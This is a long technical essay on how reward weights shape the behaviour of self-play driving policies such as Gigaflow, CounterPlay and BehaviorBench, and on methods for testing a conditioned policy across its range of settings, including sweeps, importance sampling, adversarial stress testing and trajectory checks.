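A high comfort weight can make driving less safe because it penalises hard braking. Suppose a Tartu car is travelling at 10 m/s. Stopping at its maximum braking level, 4 m/s², takes 2.5 seconds and breaks the comfort limit at each of 25 steps, which reduces the reward by 0.25 at the maximum comfort weight. The next-hardest level, 2.67 m/s², breaks no limit. A crash at 10 m/s reduces the reward by 2. Ignoring future rewards, the car therefore gains from braking at 4 m/s² instead of 2.67 m/s² only if this lowers the risk of such a crash by more than 12.5 percentage points. Halving the comfort weight would halve this threshold. Setting every penalty to its maximum, as the Tartu team did, may therefore not produce the safest driving.

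Gigaflow's safety-first configuration also changed settings other than the reward weights. Each car perceived itself as 10 cm larger on every side, which made it leave wider gaps, and it could observe up to 40 other road users instead of 20. The team also removed the random noise from the cars' motion. The result of over 3 million km between incidents reflects all of these changes combined. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared it with the roughly 829,000 km that US drivers average between police-reported crashes, but those drivers share the road with careless ones, whereas every car in the simulation had the careful setting.

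### A speeding penalty of zero

The "careful-driver" setting in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* has a speeding weight of zero, so the reward it describes has no penalty for speeding. In training, the weight ranged from 0 to 1.

The zero weight on the speeding penalty matters less than it seems, because Gigapixel also caps the speed of vehicles that choose their acceleration directly. The teacher policy drives this way, so it could hardly have demonstrated speeding to the camera-based policy that learned by copying it. But the camera-based policy outputs a planned path rather than an acceleration, and real roads have no such cap. A developer who copied these values into a system without a cap would remove the only penalty for going too fast.

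The speed limit itself is also loose. It is the recorded driver's top speed plus a tolerance, and the careful setting uses the maximum tolerance of 5 m/s. If the recorded driver reached 50 km/h, the limit is 68 km/h, even if the posted limit is lower.

### Fitting the setting to a human driver

Instead of choosing the values by hand, a developer could search for the setting that best matches a good human driver. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest this as an extra step after training. In symbols, the search looks for

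$$w^{*} = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[d(\tau_w, \tau_{\text{human}})\right]$$

where $\tau_w$ is the policy's trajectory under setting $w$, $\tau_{\text{human}}$ is the recorded one, and $d$ measures the distance between them.

Another of their experiments points to a weakness in this plan. They drew 200 random settings, drove each through nuPlan scenes and grouped the trajectories into clusters. They then measured which reward parameter was most informative about a trajectory's cluster, fixed that parameter, and repeated the analysis. The preferred lane offset came first, followed by the goal radius, the lane-centring weight, the comfort weight and the two lane-alignment weights.

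The four remaining parameters are the weights for collisions, leaving the road, reversing and red lights. If these weights barely affect the trajectory in ordinary scenes, recordings of ordinary driving contain little information about their correct values. A fit could find the right lane offset and still leave the collision weight almost undetermined. The developer would have to obtain recordings of close calls, which are rare, or set the safety weights separately.

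The fit would also copy the driver's faults, including any habit of speeding. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues specify an "ideal" driver, but deciding which driver is ideal means choosing a driving style.

### Repairing a hesitant setting

A developer may find a setting that is acceptable in most situations but too hesitant in some. *CounterPlay* uses the policy's other styles to correct such a setting. Its original policy trained for 100 billion steps with BehaviorBench's recipe, and its deployment setting is BehaviorBench's normal style. The method works as follows:

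1. The policy drives in ordinary self-play, and the simulator saves the scene every half second. A task fails if the car collides, leaves the road or runs out of time.
2. For each failed task it examines, the method picks a saved moment between 0.5 and 6 seconds before the failure, using the critic's value estimates.
3. From that moment, the simulator runs the scene once with the car's original weights and once in each of five styles: cautious, normal, aggressive and the two midpoints between them.
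4. The method keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal in time without colliding or leaving the road. It also rejects any retry in which another vehicle crashes or leaves the road when it would not have done so, or would have done so later, under the original weights.
5. The simulator repeats the best remaining retry with fresh random draws. If the retry fails this time, the method discards the whole search.
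6. Further training teaches the policy to act on its deployment setting as it did in the successful retry.

The second step needs a moment early enough for a different style to help, but late enough for the retry to concern the decision that went wrong. The method takes the highest value estimate in the window, $V_{\max}$, and the estimate at the failure, $V_f$, and sets a threshold halfway between them:

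$$V_{\text{thr}} = V_{\max} - 0.5\,(V_{\max} - V_f)$$

It then goes back to the latest saved moment whose estimated value is at or above the threshold. Suppose the estimated values at five, three, two and one seconds before the failure are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the value at the failure is 0.1. The threshold is 0.5, so the retry starts two seconds before the failure.

The last step adds a second term to the usual PPO loss:

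$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + 0.5\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau^{*}}\left[\frac{1}{|\tau^{*}|}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\left(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid o_t, w^{*})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, w_{\text{dep}})\right)\right]$$

Here $\tau^{*}$ is a successful retry, $w^{*}$ is the style that produced it, $w_{\text{dep}}$ is the deployment setting, and $\bar{\pi}$ is a frozen copy of the policy. The term is small when the policy under $w_{\text{dep}}$ chooses the same actions as the frozen copy did under $w^{*}$. Training leaves the deployment reward weights unchanged, but in some situations the car now drives as it would on another setting.

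About 41% of the searches found an acceptable retry, and 88% of those retries passed the repeat run. One repeat is a weak test, since a manoeuvre that works only half the time has an even chance of passing. The check on other vehicles is also narrow, since a retry passes even if it forces another driver to brake hard, as long as that driver neither crashes nor leaves the road.

### What the retries repaired

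The extra training took a billion steps, 1% of the original amount. In BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, the average score over the eight kinds of traffic rose from 58.5 to 66.6. Continuing ordinary self-play for the same number of steps raised it only to 58.7. In the random scenes, the score rose from 66.8 to 75.9, compared with 68.2 for continued self-play.

*CounterPlay* sorts the interactive drives by what happened to the original policy and reports how many of each kind the later policies complete without a collision or leaving the road. Converted to 1,000 drives, the figures are:

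| Outcome with the original policy | Drives | Clean after continued self-play | Clean after the retry method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 684 | 659 | 650 |
| Ran out of time | 231 | 11 | 106 |
| At-fault collision | 38 | 11 | 15 |
| Collision that was not its fault | 45 | 4 | 17 |
| Left the road | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 686 | 789 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from timeouts. The retry method fixed 45.9% of them, compared with 4.9% for continued self-play. With the retry method, the policy also failed about 34 drives that it had previously completed, slightly more than the 25 with continued self-play.

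Each task lasts 9.1 seconds and takes its goal from the recorded drive, so a car can time out because it waits a few seconds longer than the human driver did. In some of the repaired timeouts, the training may therefore have sped up slow but reasonable driving rather than fixed a car that was stuck in the road.

Changing the driving style between retries is essential to the method. When every retry kept the car's original weights, the score was only 59.8. The aggressive style contributes most. A version that used it for all five retries scored 65.8, less than a point below the full method. A version that used only the cautious style scored 57.0, below the original policy. Using the full range of styles led to somewhat fewer at-fault collisions than using the aggressive style alone (2.6% against 3.1%), though the difference is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

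The starting moment also affects the score. Going back a fixed one second gave 62.8, three seconds gave 65.2 and five seconds gave 64.6. Leaving out the repeat run hardly changed the score, but at-fault collisions rose from 2.6% to 3.1%. This fits the purpose of the repeat run, which is to remove successes that depended on luck.

### Progress against collisions

A developer could also reduce timeouts without further training by choosing a more aggressive setting. *CounterPlay* compares the two approaches in the interactive scenes. Each cell below gives the score, then the at-fault collision rate. The two "copying" policies learned to imitate one style on the normal setting, without a search for failures.

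| Policy | Normal setting | Halfway | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5, 3.75% | 64.2, 4.03% | 69.9, 4.38% |
| Continued self-play | 58.7, 2.17% | 64.7, 2.75% | 69.5, 3.12% |
| Copying the cautious style | 61.2, 1.86% | 65.8, 1.90% | 68.9, 2.20% |
| Copying the aggressive style | 65.4, 4.46% | 70.1, 4.62% | 66.2, 5.08% |
| Retry method | 66.6, 2.57% | 73.6, 1.79% | 73.6, 1.92% |

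Switching the original policy from the normal to the aggressive setting raises its score by 11.3 points, more than the retry method gains on the normal setting. The switch also raises the policy's at-fault collision rate by 0.63 percentage points.

Whether the aggressive setting is better than the normal one depends on how bad a collision is. BehaviorBench gives a car zero for causing a crash, and also for arriving late. Over 1,000 drives, the aggressive setting gains the equivalent of 113 perfect drives and causes about six more collisions, or roughly 18 perfect drives for each extra collision. That gain already counts the zero scores for crashes, so a developer should prefer the normal setting if the further harm from a crash is worse than losing 18 perfect drives. Each drive lasts nine seconds, so most people would surely consider the crash worse.

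The retry method offers a better trade-off. On the halfway setting, it has the lowest collision rate in the table and almost the highest score. On the normal setting, which it was meant to improve, the at-fault collision rate fell from 3.75% to 2.57%, but continued self-play lowered it further, to 2.17%. The fall is therefore not evidence that the retries made normal driving safer.

The names of the settings also become unreliable after the extra training. The "normal" setting then has a higher collision rate than the "aggressive" one, although the rates vary enough between training runs that the order could be due to chance. A developer who changes a policy after choosing its setting needs to compare the settings again, preferably in new scenes, because the best score among 15 combinations in one table tends to overstate how well that combination will do elsewhere.

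All of these rates are far too high for a real road, although the scenes are deliberately difficult. A thousand drives of 9.1 seconds last about two and a half hours in total, so even a rate of 1.79% means at least one at-fault collision every nine minutes. The method did more than adapt to copies of the original policy. Four of the eight kinds of traffic use that policy, but the gains over continued self-play were larger in unfamiliar traffic, at 10.0 points with replayed cars and 8.8 with rule-driven ones.

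### When caution is dangerous

Counting only at-fault collisions can make a hesitant car look safer than it is, because if it stops unexpectedly and another car hits it from behind, the collision usually counts as the other driver's fault. In the interactive scenes, the original policy had a higher rate of not-at-fault collisions (4.5%) than at-fault ones (3.8%). The retry method turned 38% of the not-at-fault collisions into clean drives, compared with 9% for continued self-play, so a car can evidently avoid some crashes that would not be its fault.

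Some of the risk a cautious car creates also appears in other drivers' collision rates, as it did for the imitation policy when it drove among BehaviorBench's cautious cars.

A cautious setting can also leave a car blocking the road. With every penalty weight at its maximum, a car driven by the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to overtake when another vehicle was coming towards it. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, both vehicles braked in time, but neither then moved to clear the road. The team did not repeat the test with lower weights, so the setting may not be the cause.

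*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* offers more support for caution. It compared its camera-based self-play policy with the same network trained to imitate human drivers, using HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes as realistic images. In the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause collisions, the imitator scored 32.5 and the self-play policy 21.6. The imitator tended to drive fast enough to escape, whereas the self-play policy gave way and often got stuck. Over the whole benchmark, however, the self-play policy's collisions happened at an average of 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitator, a roughly sevenfold difference in kinetic energy for the same car.

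Stopping at the entrance to a quiet junction is mostly an inconvenience, but stopping in a fast lane is a hazard, so a system that treats stopping as safe everywhere would be wrong on a freeway. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cases in which cars had stopped dead on freeways before the impacts. The article does not establish why they stopped or link the crashes to a chosen driving style.

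One response is to use different settings in different places, such as a patient one near crosswalks and a more decisive one for merging. Gigaflow's policy has no memory and reads its reward weights at every step, so changing them during a drive is technically simple. The policy in *CounterPlay* has a memory, and its successful retries show that changing the style partway through a drive can work there too. Nobody has yet shown that a car can determine in advance when to switch, because the retry method chooses the time only after the task has failed.

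### Driving styles in Tesla and Waymo vehicles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which a human driver must supervise, lets the driver choose its driving style from a menu of speed profiles. In October 2025, Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, which drove faster and changed lanes more often than the existing Hurry profile. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), contacted Tesla about it that month.

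The regulator was already looking at the system's behaviour more generally. On 9 October 2025, it opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, of about 2.88 million Teslas because cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes (Sina, *288万辆特斯拉被调查*, 2026).

A year later, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) recorded a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. The review, opened on 9 October 2026, covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, and the record lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA will use the review to decide whether to grant or deny the petition, and has not found that the cars were speeding.

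Waymo said in 2025 that it had made all its robotaxis more assertive so that they could cope with busy city streets. A robotaxi that always gives way can hold up the traffic behind it, much like the cautious cars in BehaviorBench.

A company could offer a menu of driving profiles or make its fleet more assertive by using separate networks, a planner with adjustable speed limits and gaps, or imitation of different groups of human drivers, so neither is evidence of reward conditioning. Similarly, running red lights could result from a low stop-line weight or from a camera that fails to detect the light. Only a description of how the company trained its system could show whether it used reward conditioning.

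### Who should set the style

The case for letting owners choose the driving style is that people already choose how they drive. Some passengers get carsick, and others are in a hurry. Braking more gently or keeping slightly to the right of the lane centre affects other people very little.

Collision risk is different because other people bear part of it. Suppose a crash would do equal damage to two cars. An owner who considers only their own car will accept a quicker style as long as the time saved is worth more than the added risk to it. Counting both cars doubles the expected damage, so this owner accepts up to twice as much risk as they should. An aggressive profile also makes people who chose a cautious one less safe, since the Tartu counts suggest that careful drivers collide more often among careless ones.

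As a compromise, the maker could fix the weights for collisions, red lights and leaving the road, and let the owner adjust comfort and lane position. The maker would have to check that each adjustment changes only the behaviour it is meant to change. In BehaviorBench, removing the comfort weight also made the car faster, so a comfort control could unintentionally change speed too.

The maker is in the best position to choose the remaining weights, since it can test thousands of settings and measure the results. But it also has commercial reasons to prefer quick trips, and its choice applies to the entire fleet at once, so a bad choice causes trouble at every junction where the cars operate.

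A regulator could hardly prescribe the weights themselves, because the same collision weight can lead to very different risks depending on the rest of the reward and the discount factor. Weights also stop being a reliable guide once a developer retrains the policy, as happened with the normal setting in *CounterPlay*.

Limits on behaviour avoid this problem because a regulator can apply them to any system. A school-zone speed limit, for example, is the same for every car, and a regulator can check it without knowing the reward. Collision limits are harder to write because collision rates depend on the surrounding traffic, so approval tests would have to specify that traffic. The tests would also need to count obstruction and other drivers' crashes nearby, or a maker could meet the limit with cars that stop in any uncertain situation.

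## Testing a conditioned policy across its range of settings

Running an ordinary policy through enough scenes shows how it drives. With a conditioned policy, those runs cover only one setting, and the network may drive quite differently at another. *TerraZero* reports some of the best benchmark scores for a self-play policy, with 94.2 out of 100 on a set of mostly routine nuPlan scenes and 70.9 on InterPlan, a set of rare situations such as construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians. Both scores come from one trained network, conditioned separately for each benchmark. The results show that each benchmark has a setting that works well, but not whether one setting would do well on both or how the network drives at other settings.

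### What Gigaflow's 17.5 years covers

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, of driving between incidents. They measured this in their own simulator, with every driver on the safety-first setting. The two figures imply an average speed of about 20 km/h, so the test represents busy city driving.

They cite a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km and a human rate as high as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. The second rate is 33 times the first, so how the policy compares with human drivers depends heavily on the location and on which crashes are counted.

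The result is good evidence that the network can drive reliably for a long time when everyone around it is careful and drives the same way. It gives little evidence about other settings. In the Tartu training run, pairs of drivers with very low collision weights crashed about 13 times as often as pairs with no such drivers, and a Gigaflow test that included such drivers might also give a much worse figure.

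The result is also weak evidence of how the policy would perform in human traffic. BehaviorBench's unconditioned policy caused eight times as many collisions among rule-driven cars as among its own copies. If Gigaflow's policy worsened by the same factor away from its copies, its 3 million km, well above the US average for human drivers, would fall to about 375,000 km, less than half that average. This is only an illustration, because the eightfold figure comes from a different policy in deliberately difficult scenes.

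### A procedure for sweeping the settings

A test of the whole family could go as follows:

1. Fix the permitted range of each weight, meaning the values that the car could ever receive in use.
2. Change one weight at a time, and keep the scene, the goal and the vehicle the same.
3. Use the same random draws for every setting in a given scene.
4. Test combinations of weights, including the corners of the range, where every weight is at its minimum or maximum.
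5. Repeat the test with several traffic models.
6. Count harm to every road user, and keep each simulation running until a fixed end time.

Distelzweig and colleagues carried out a version of the second step, with two values for each of six parameters. Their benchmark also provides eight traffic models for the fifth step. *CounterPlay* contains methods for the third and sixth steps. No team discussed so far has published a test that combines all six.

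Test values should lie where behaviour changes. In Tartu, the off-road weight affected driving only between 0 and about 0.25. Testing only 0, 0.5 and 1 would show that the weight matters but miss the whole transition. A quick first pass with ten or twenty values per weight would show where to place the rest.

The third step removes much of the noise from a comparison. To pick an action from the policy's probabilities, the simulator draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1. *CounterPlay* uses the same $u$ for each vehicle at each step in every version of a scene:

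$$a = F^{-1}(u;\, \pi(\cdot \mid o, w))$$

Here $F^{-1}$ lays the actions end to end from 0 to 1, each over a stretch as long as its probability, and returns the action whose stretch contains $u$. Suppose that at one setting the policy brakes with probability 30%, holds its speed with 50% and accelerates with 20%, while at a bolder setting the probabilities are 20%, 50% and 30%. With a shared draw, the two settings give different actions only if $u$ falls between 0.2 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 0.8, which happens 20% of the time. With separate draws, the actions would differ 63% of the time, mostly by chance.

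The saving can be large when failures are rare. Cutting the collision weight in BehaviorBench raised at-fault collisions from 37 to 49 in 1,000 drives. With independent runs, the standard error of that difference would be about nine. If 30 scenes ended in a collision under both settings, only 26 scenes would have different outcomes, and the standard error would fall to about five. Shared draws become less useful as two runs diverge, because the cars soon face different situations.

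Testing combinations of weights matters because the weights interact. For example, whether a driver runs a red light depends on its stop-line weight, its collision weight and the value of the goals ahead. Varying one weight at a time from a careful setting could miss failures, because the other penalties would still restrain the driver.

The full grid of ten weights at three levels has 59,049 settings. A developer could begin with far fewer:

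| Part of the sweep | Settings |
|---|---|
| The middle setting, and one weight changed at a time | 21 |
| Two weights changed at a time | 180 |
| All corners | 1,024 |
| Total | 1,225 |

This covers 2% of the full grid. It would miss a fault that appears only when three weights are unusual and the rest are near the middle, so the developer should also test settings drawn at random. If a faulty region takes up a thousandth of the permitted range, about 3,000 random settings give a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. The tester then has to run enough scenes on that setting for the fault to show.

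The sixth step needs a fixed end time because a simulation that stops when the ego vehicle arrives will miss a pile-up behind it. *CounterPlay* therefore runs every version of a scene to the original deadline before it checks for harm to other vehicles. The same check would work for a sweep, and a tester could add hard braking and long delays to the list of harms.

### How many runs a sweep needs

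Suppose a setting fails with probability $p$ in each run. The chance of no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. When this chance is 5%, $p$ is the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 runs produce no failures, they support an upper bound of one failure in 1,000 runs, and a bound of one in 10,000 needs 30,000 such runs. Establishing the tighter bound for each of the 59,049 settings would take about 1.8 billion runs.

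A BehaviorBench run has 91 steps. *TerraZero* reports 1.3 million agent-steps per second on one server-grade graphics processor, where an agent-step is one step by one vehicle. At that speed, the full sweep would take about 34 hours if the policy controlled one vehicle per scene, or 46 days if it controlled 32. The reduced sweep of 1,225 settings would take 43 minutes with one vehicle or 23 hours with 32.

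The speed comes from a training job, and evaluation software can be much slower. Distelzweig and colleagues ran a rule-based driver on a single processor core and found that a 15-second scene took 1.84 seconds in BehaviorBench and 27.25 seconds in nuPlan. At those rates, 1.8 billion such scenes would take about 100 core-years in BehaviorBench and 1,500 core-years in nuPlan.

The 95% confidence level applies to each setting separately. A setting that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. If all 59,049 settings failed at that rate, about 2,900 would pass by chance. To ensure with 95% confidence that no setting with a failure rate above the limit passes, we would need about 140,000 clean runs per setting, which would increase the time from 34 hours to nearly seven days.

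Drawing a random setting for every run would save time, but it would bound only the average failure rate over the range, which can be low even if some settings are dangerous. After 30,000 runs without a failure, the bound would be one in 10,000. The average would be exactly that if a thousandth of the range failed in one run out of ten and the rest never failed. A car that used a setting from that thousandth would fail, on average, once every 91 seconds of driving.

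One failure in 10,000 runs is also a weak standard for a road vehicle. Each run lasts 9.1 seconds, so this rate allows one failure every 25 hours of driving. On BehaviorBench's normal setting, a car averages about 9 m/s and covers about 81 m per run, so the US figure of 829,000 km per crash corresponds to roughly one crash in 10 million runs. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30 million clean runs for each setting, a thousand times as many as before. The full grid would then take one graphics processor four years with one controlled vehicle per scene, or 128 years with 32. A company with 1,000 processors could finish the 128-year job in about seven weeks.

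### Why more computing does not settle the question

As failures become rarer, faults in the simulator cause a larger share of them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that extremely rare software bugs would have caused most of the collisions and road departures in Gigaflow. They repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the failures and removed those caused by coding errors or numerical inaccuracies. Most of the remaining road departures happened at thin gaps in the road surface, some less than a millimetre wide, caused by inaccuracies in the map files.

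The policy's developers attribute many of its recorded failures to faults in the benchmarks. In CARLA, they attribute 33% of infractions to gridlock caused by the simulator's own traffic, 20% to pedestrians or cyclists who dart into the road without reacting, and 16% to imprecise checks for stop signs and red lights. Of the 187 collisions in Waymax, they judged that 55.6% were unavoidable and caused by rule-driven cars, and that 41.7% came from scenes that began with the vehicle already in a collision. The developers were assessing their own policy, but they published videos of every infraction.

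Someone also has to make such judgements for a sweep. If every setting failed once in 10,000 runs, the full grid would produce about 177,000 failures. A team can watch 187 videos, but it would need software to sort 177,000, and sorting errors could easily be larger than a failure rate of one in 10,000.

Features missing from a simulator cause the opposite error, because they hide failures. BehaviorBench has no traffic lights, so a sweep of the stop-line weight there would show no red-light violations at any value, however many runs it included. Gigaflow largely leaves out perception, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that an operational system would have to model it much more closely. A setting that is safe when the policy receives exact positions may leave too small a gap when the car misjudges a distance by a metre.

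The choice of test scenes also has a large effect on scores. PDM, the rule-based planner from BehaviorBench, scores 92 on the routine nuPlan scenes and 42 on InterPlan. *TerraZero* took policies trained on different maps and tested them in several cities and datasets. Their realism and safety scores depended on where they were tested and hardly at all on where they were trained.

To convert even a precise failure rate for a set of scenes into a rate per kilometre, the tester has to know how often each kind of scene occurs on the roads where the car will drive. Running the same 1,000 scenes 30 times with new random draws gives 30,000 runs but tests no other situations. The realism of the simulator and the choice of scenes therefore limit a sweep more than computing time does.

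### Directed search for failures

Most randomly sampled runs contain only uneventful driving. A directed search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones, so that it finds failures sooner.

The search can still estimate a failure rate if it keeps track of how much it distorts the traffic. This is importance sampling. If the test draws a situation $x$ with probability $q(x)$ and the real world produces it with probability $p(x)$, each crash counts with weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

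$$\hat{p}_{\text{crash}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{crash in run } i]\; \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one run out of 1,000 in ordinary traffic, and the test raises this to one in two. Each crash after a cut-in then has a weight of 0.002. If 1,000 test runs produce ten such crashes and no others, the estimated crash rate is one in 50,000. Random sampling would need about 50,000 runs to produce one crash.

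Feng, Sun and colleagues used this principle in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). They trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments and drive normally otherwise. Their training method removed uneventful moments from the data, much as Gigaflow discards training steps that would contribute little to learning. In tests with a real automated car on a track and simulated traffic, the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

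Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most probable way to make a system fail. Researchers first developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a commercial self-driving truck planner. In their simulated scene, a car cuts in front of the truck. An adversary, trained by reinforcement learning, adds an error to the position at which the truck perceives that car. The adversary's reward is

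$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run ends in a collision} \\ -\alpha - c\, d_{\min} & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(a) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between the vehicles during the run, and $p(a)$ is the probability density of the error $a$ under an assumed sensor model. The adversary therefore tries to cause a collision with errors that are as ordinary as possible. In the model, errors grow with distance. For a car 50 m ahead, their standard deviation is 2 m along the road.

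Warner and colleagues compared this with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS starts with 500 random sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on them, and repeats the process with new samples from the model.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | Not applicable |
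| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

By the earlier formula, 2,000 clean runs only put an upper bound of about 0.15% on the planner's failure rate, so the results of the random test and the two searches are consistent. Each search also had 1,000 training runs before these tests, so the difference in the number of runs is smaller than 300 against 2,000 suggests.

The 94.6% measures how well the adversary had learned its task, not how often the truck would crash in practice, because the adversary chose errors that are very unlikely under the sensor model. AST also kept finding variations of one pattern. DiFS found fewer collisions, but they were more varied and resulted from much more likely errors. AST is therefore better for finding an example of a failure quickly, and DiFS is better for learning what is likely to go wrong.

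Warner and colleagues also classified the nine collisions in the DiFS test. They judged four unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², and attributed the other five to the planner. But a truck that reacts too late can reach a point where no braking would help, and the measure exceeded its limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average. Some of the four may therefore have been avoidable a few seconds earlier.

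### Searching over the weights

For a policy with thousands of settings, a search that keeps finding the same crash is of little use. Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of solutions that are each good and differ from one another. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a simple version called MAP-Elites, which divides a space of chosen features into a grid and stores the best solution found so far in each cell. Each round, it slightly changes a stored solution and tests the result. If the new solution scores higher than the one stored in the cell that matches its features, it takes that solution's place.

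A search for failures treats the most harmful solution as the best. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) keeps a robot's walking controller fixed and evolves the terrain to find many different ways to make it fall. The paper also cites CaDRE, which uses this approach to generate dangerous scenes for self-driving cars. *Dynasto* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for the behaviour of hostile traffic and an evolutionary search over the starting conditions, aiming to find failures that are both plausible and varied.

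These methods search over sensor errors, terrain, traffic or starting positions, but not over the reward weights of the policy under test. *CounterPlay* comes closest, since it reruns a scene under five driving styles, but it starts from a failure and looks for a style that avoids it. The same method could instead start from a successful drive and look for a permitted setting that leads to a crash.

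MAP-Elites would also suit the task. Its grid could use the stop-line and collision weights as axes, with ten levels each. Each of the 100 cells would store the scene in which a driver with those weights came closest to hitting someone, and the search would vary the traffic, the starting positions and the other eight weights. A developer could then see at which weights dangerous behaviour begins. A grid over all ten weights would have ten billion cells, so developers would have to use an earlier sweep to choose the axes.

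Such a map would show only the worst cases found, and an empty cell could mean that the setting is safe or that the search was not thorough enough. The search would also tend to find scenes in which a crash is unavoidable on any setting. The developer could identify many of these by rerunning each scene with the most careful permitted setting. If the crash still happens, the developer can learn little from it about the weights.

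### Limiting the setting and checking the trajectory

A developer can also restrict the policy's inputs and how the car uses its output. The simplest restriction is to clip each weight to its permitted range. This would stop a collision weight of twice the training maximum from reaching the policy, but an all-zero conditioning vector could still pass if the permitted ranges include zero.

A stricter design stores a few approved settings in the car and lets the rest of the software choose only among them by number. A corrupted vector would then match none of the approved ones, and the car could reject it. There would also be far fewer settings to test. With three instead of 59,049, testing all of them with 30 million runs each would take one graphics processor about two hours with one controlled vehicle per scene, or a little over two days with 32 vehicles. However, the developer could no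 longer adjust the driving style continuously and would have to repeat the test after every retraining.

Restricting a policy to approved settings does not prevent mistakes at those settings, but a separate check on the planned trajectory can catch some of them. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes such a check for trucks. The learned planner proposes several trajectories, and a safety layer called Guardrails screens them for collisions and violations of other basic constraints before the truck commits to one. PlusAI gives no figures for how often the layer intervenes or how many collisions it prevents.

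A trajectory check depends on its predictions. If it predicts that the car ahead will hold its speed, it may approve a gap that becomes too small when that car brakes. It also enforces only the rules written into it, so a check for collisions alone would approve driving through a red light at an empty junction. A car that waits forever at a junction would also pass almost every collision check.

The check can also interfere with the driving style. If it rejects most of the manoeuvres that the policy proposes at an aggressive setting, the car's behaviour comes largely from the check, and a developer who tests the policy alone will misjudge how the car drives. The sweep should therefore test the complete system and record how often the check intervenes at each setting. A setting that needs constant intervention is a poor choice even if the car never crashes in the test.

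### The hybrid planner in BehaviorBench

The hybrid planner by Distelzweig and colleagues combines rules with a learned policy in a different order. It follows the best of PDM's proposals, and uses the learned policy's eight most probable actions only if every proposal scores zero. PDM assumes that other road users will keep their current velocity for four seconds, and scores a proposal zero if it would collide, leave the road or make no progress.

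The table compares the learned policy alone with the hybrid in the interactive scenes. Each cell gives the policy's figure first.

| Traffic | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-driven | 4.0% → 0.8% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 80.2% → 76.7% |
| Log replay | 21.2% → 11.5% | 0.8% → 0.2% | 63.7% → 70.2% |
| Aggressive | 3.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.6% | 79.3% → 73.9% |
| Normal | 5.0% → 2.8% | 1.4% → 2.2% | 73.7% → 67.1% |
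| Cautious | 5.1% → 3.6% | 2.3% → 3.9% | 69.6% → 60.1% |

The hybrid had fewer at-fault collisions than the policy in every kind of traffic, but it left the road more often in traffic driven in the three conditioned styles. In cautious traffic, the two failure rates added up to 7.4% for the policy and 7.5% for the hybrid, so the rules brought no overall gain. PDM alone left the road in 3.3% of scenes with cautious traffic, compared with 0.7% with rule-driven traffic, so the rule-based part of the hybrid may be causing the extra departures. Testing only with rule-driven traffic would not have revealed this problem.

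On the routine nuPlan scenes, the hybrid scored 92.5, PDM alone 92.1 and the learned policy alone 67.2. The hybrid's performance in ordinary driving evidently comes mostly from PDM's rules. The learned policy is more useful in interactive scenes, where PDM often gets stuck.

In the interactive scenes, the hybrid scored worse when it simulated the policy's actions for more than a second. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the fixed predictions for other vehicles. If simulated drivers never give way, almost every merge looks dangerous, and the error grows with the length of the simulation.

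The hybrid is weaker than a safety layer that can veto any action, because the learned policy takes over when the rules yield no acceptable trajectory. If all eight of the policy's actions also score zero, the algorithm still executes one of them. A vehicle on the road would need a further fallback, such as braking gently or pulling over where there is room.

The experiment used the unconditioned policy. With a conditioned policy, the eight most probable actions would depend on the setting, and under a reckless setting they might not include braking. A developer could use the most careful approved setting to choose the actions whenever the rules fail, whatever style the car is using. Nobody has tested this, and some of *CounterPlay*'s results suggest that the most careful style is not always the one that gets a car out of danger.

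### What standards and approval rules ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate for the situation. It calls for the maker to identify the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test known dangerous scenarios and look for unknown ones. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which arguably includes a driver selecting the fastest style near a school.

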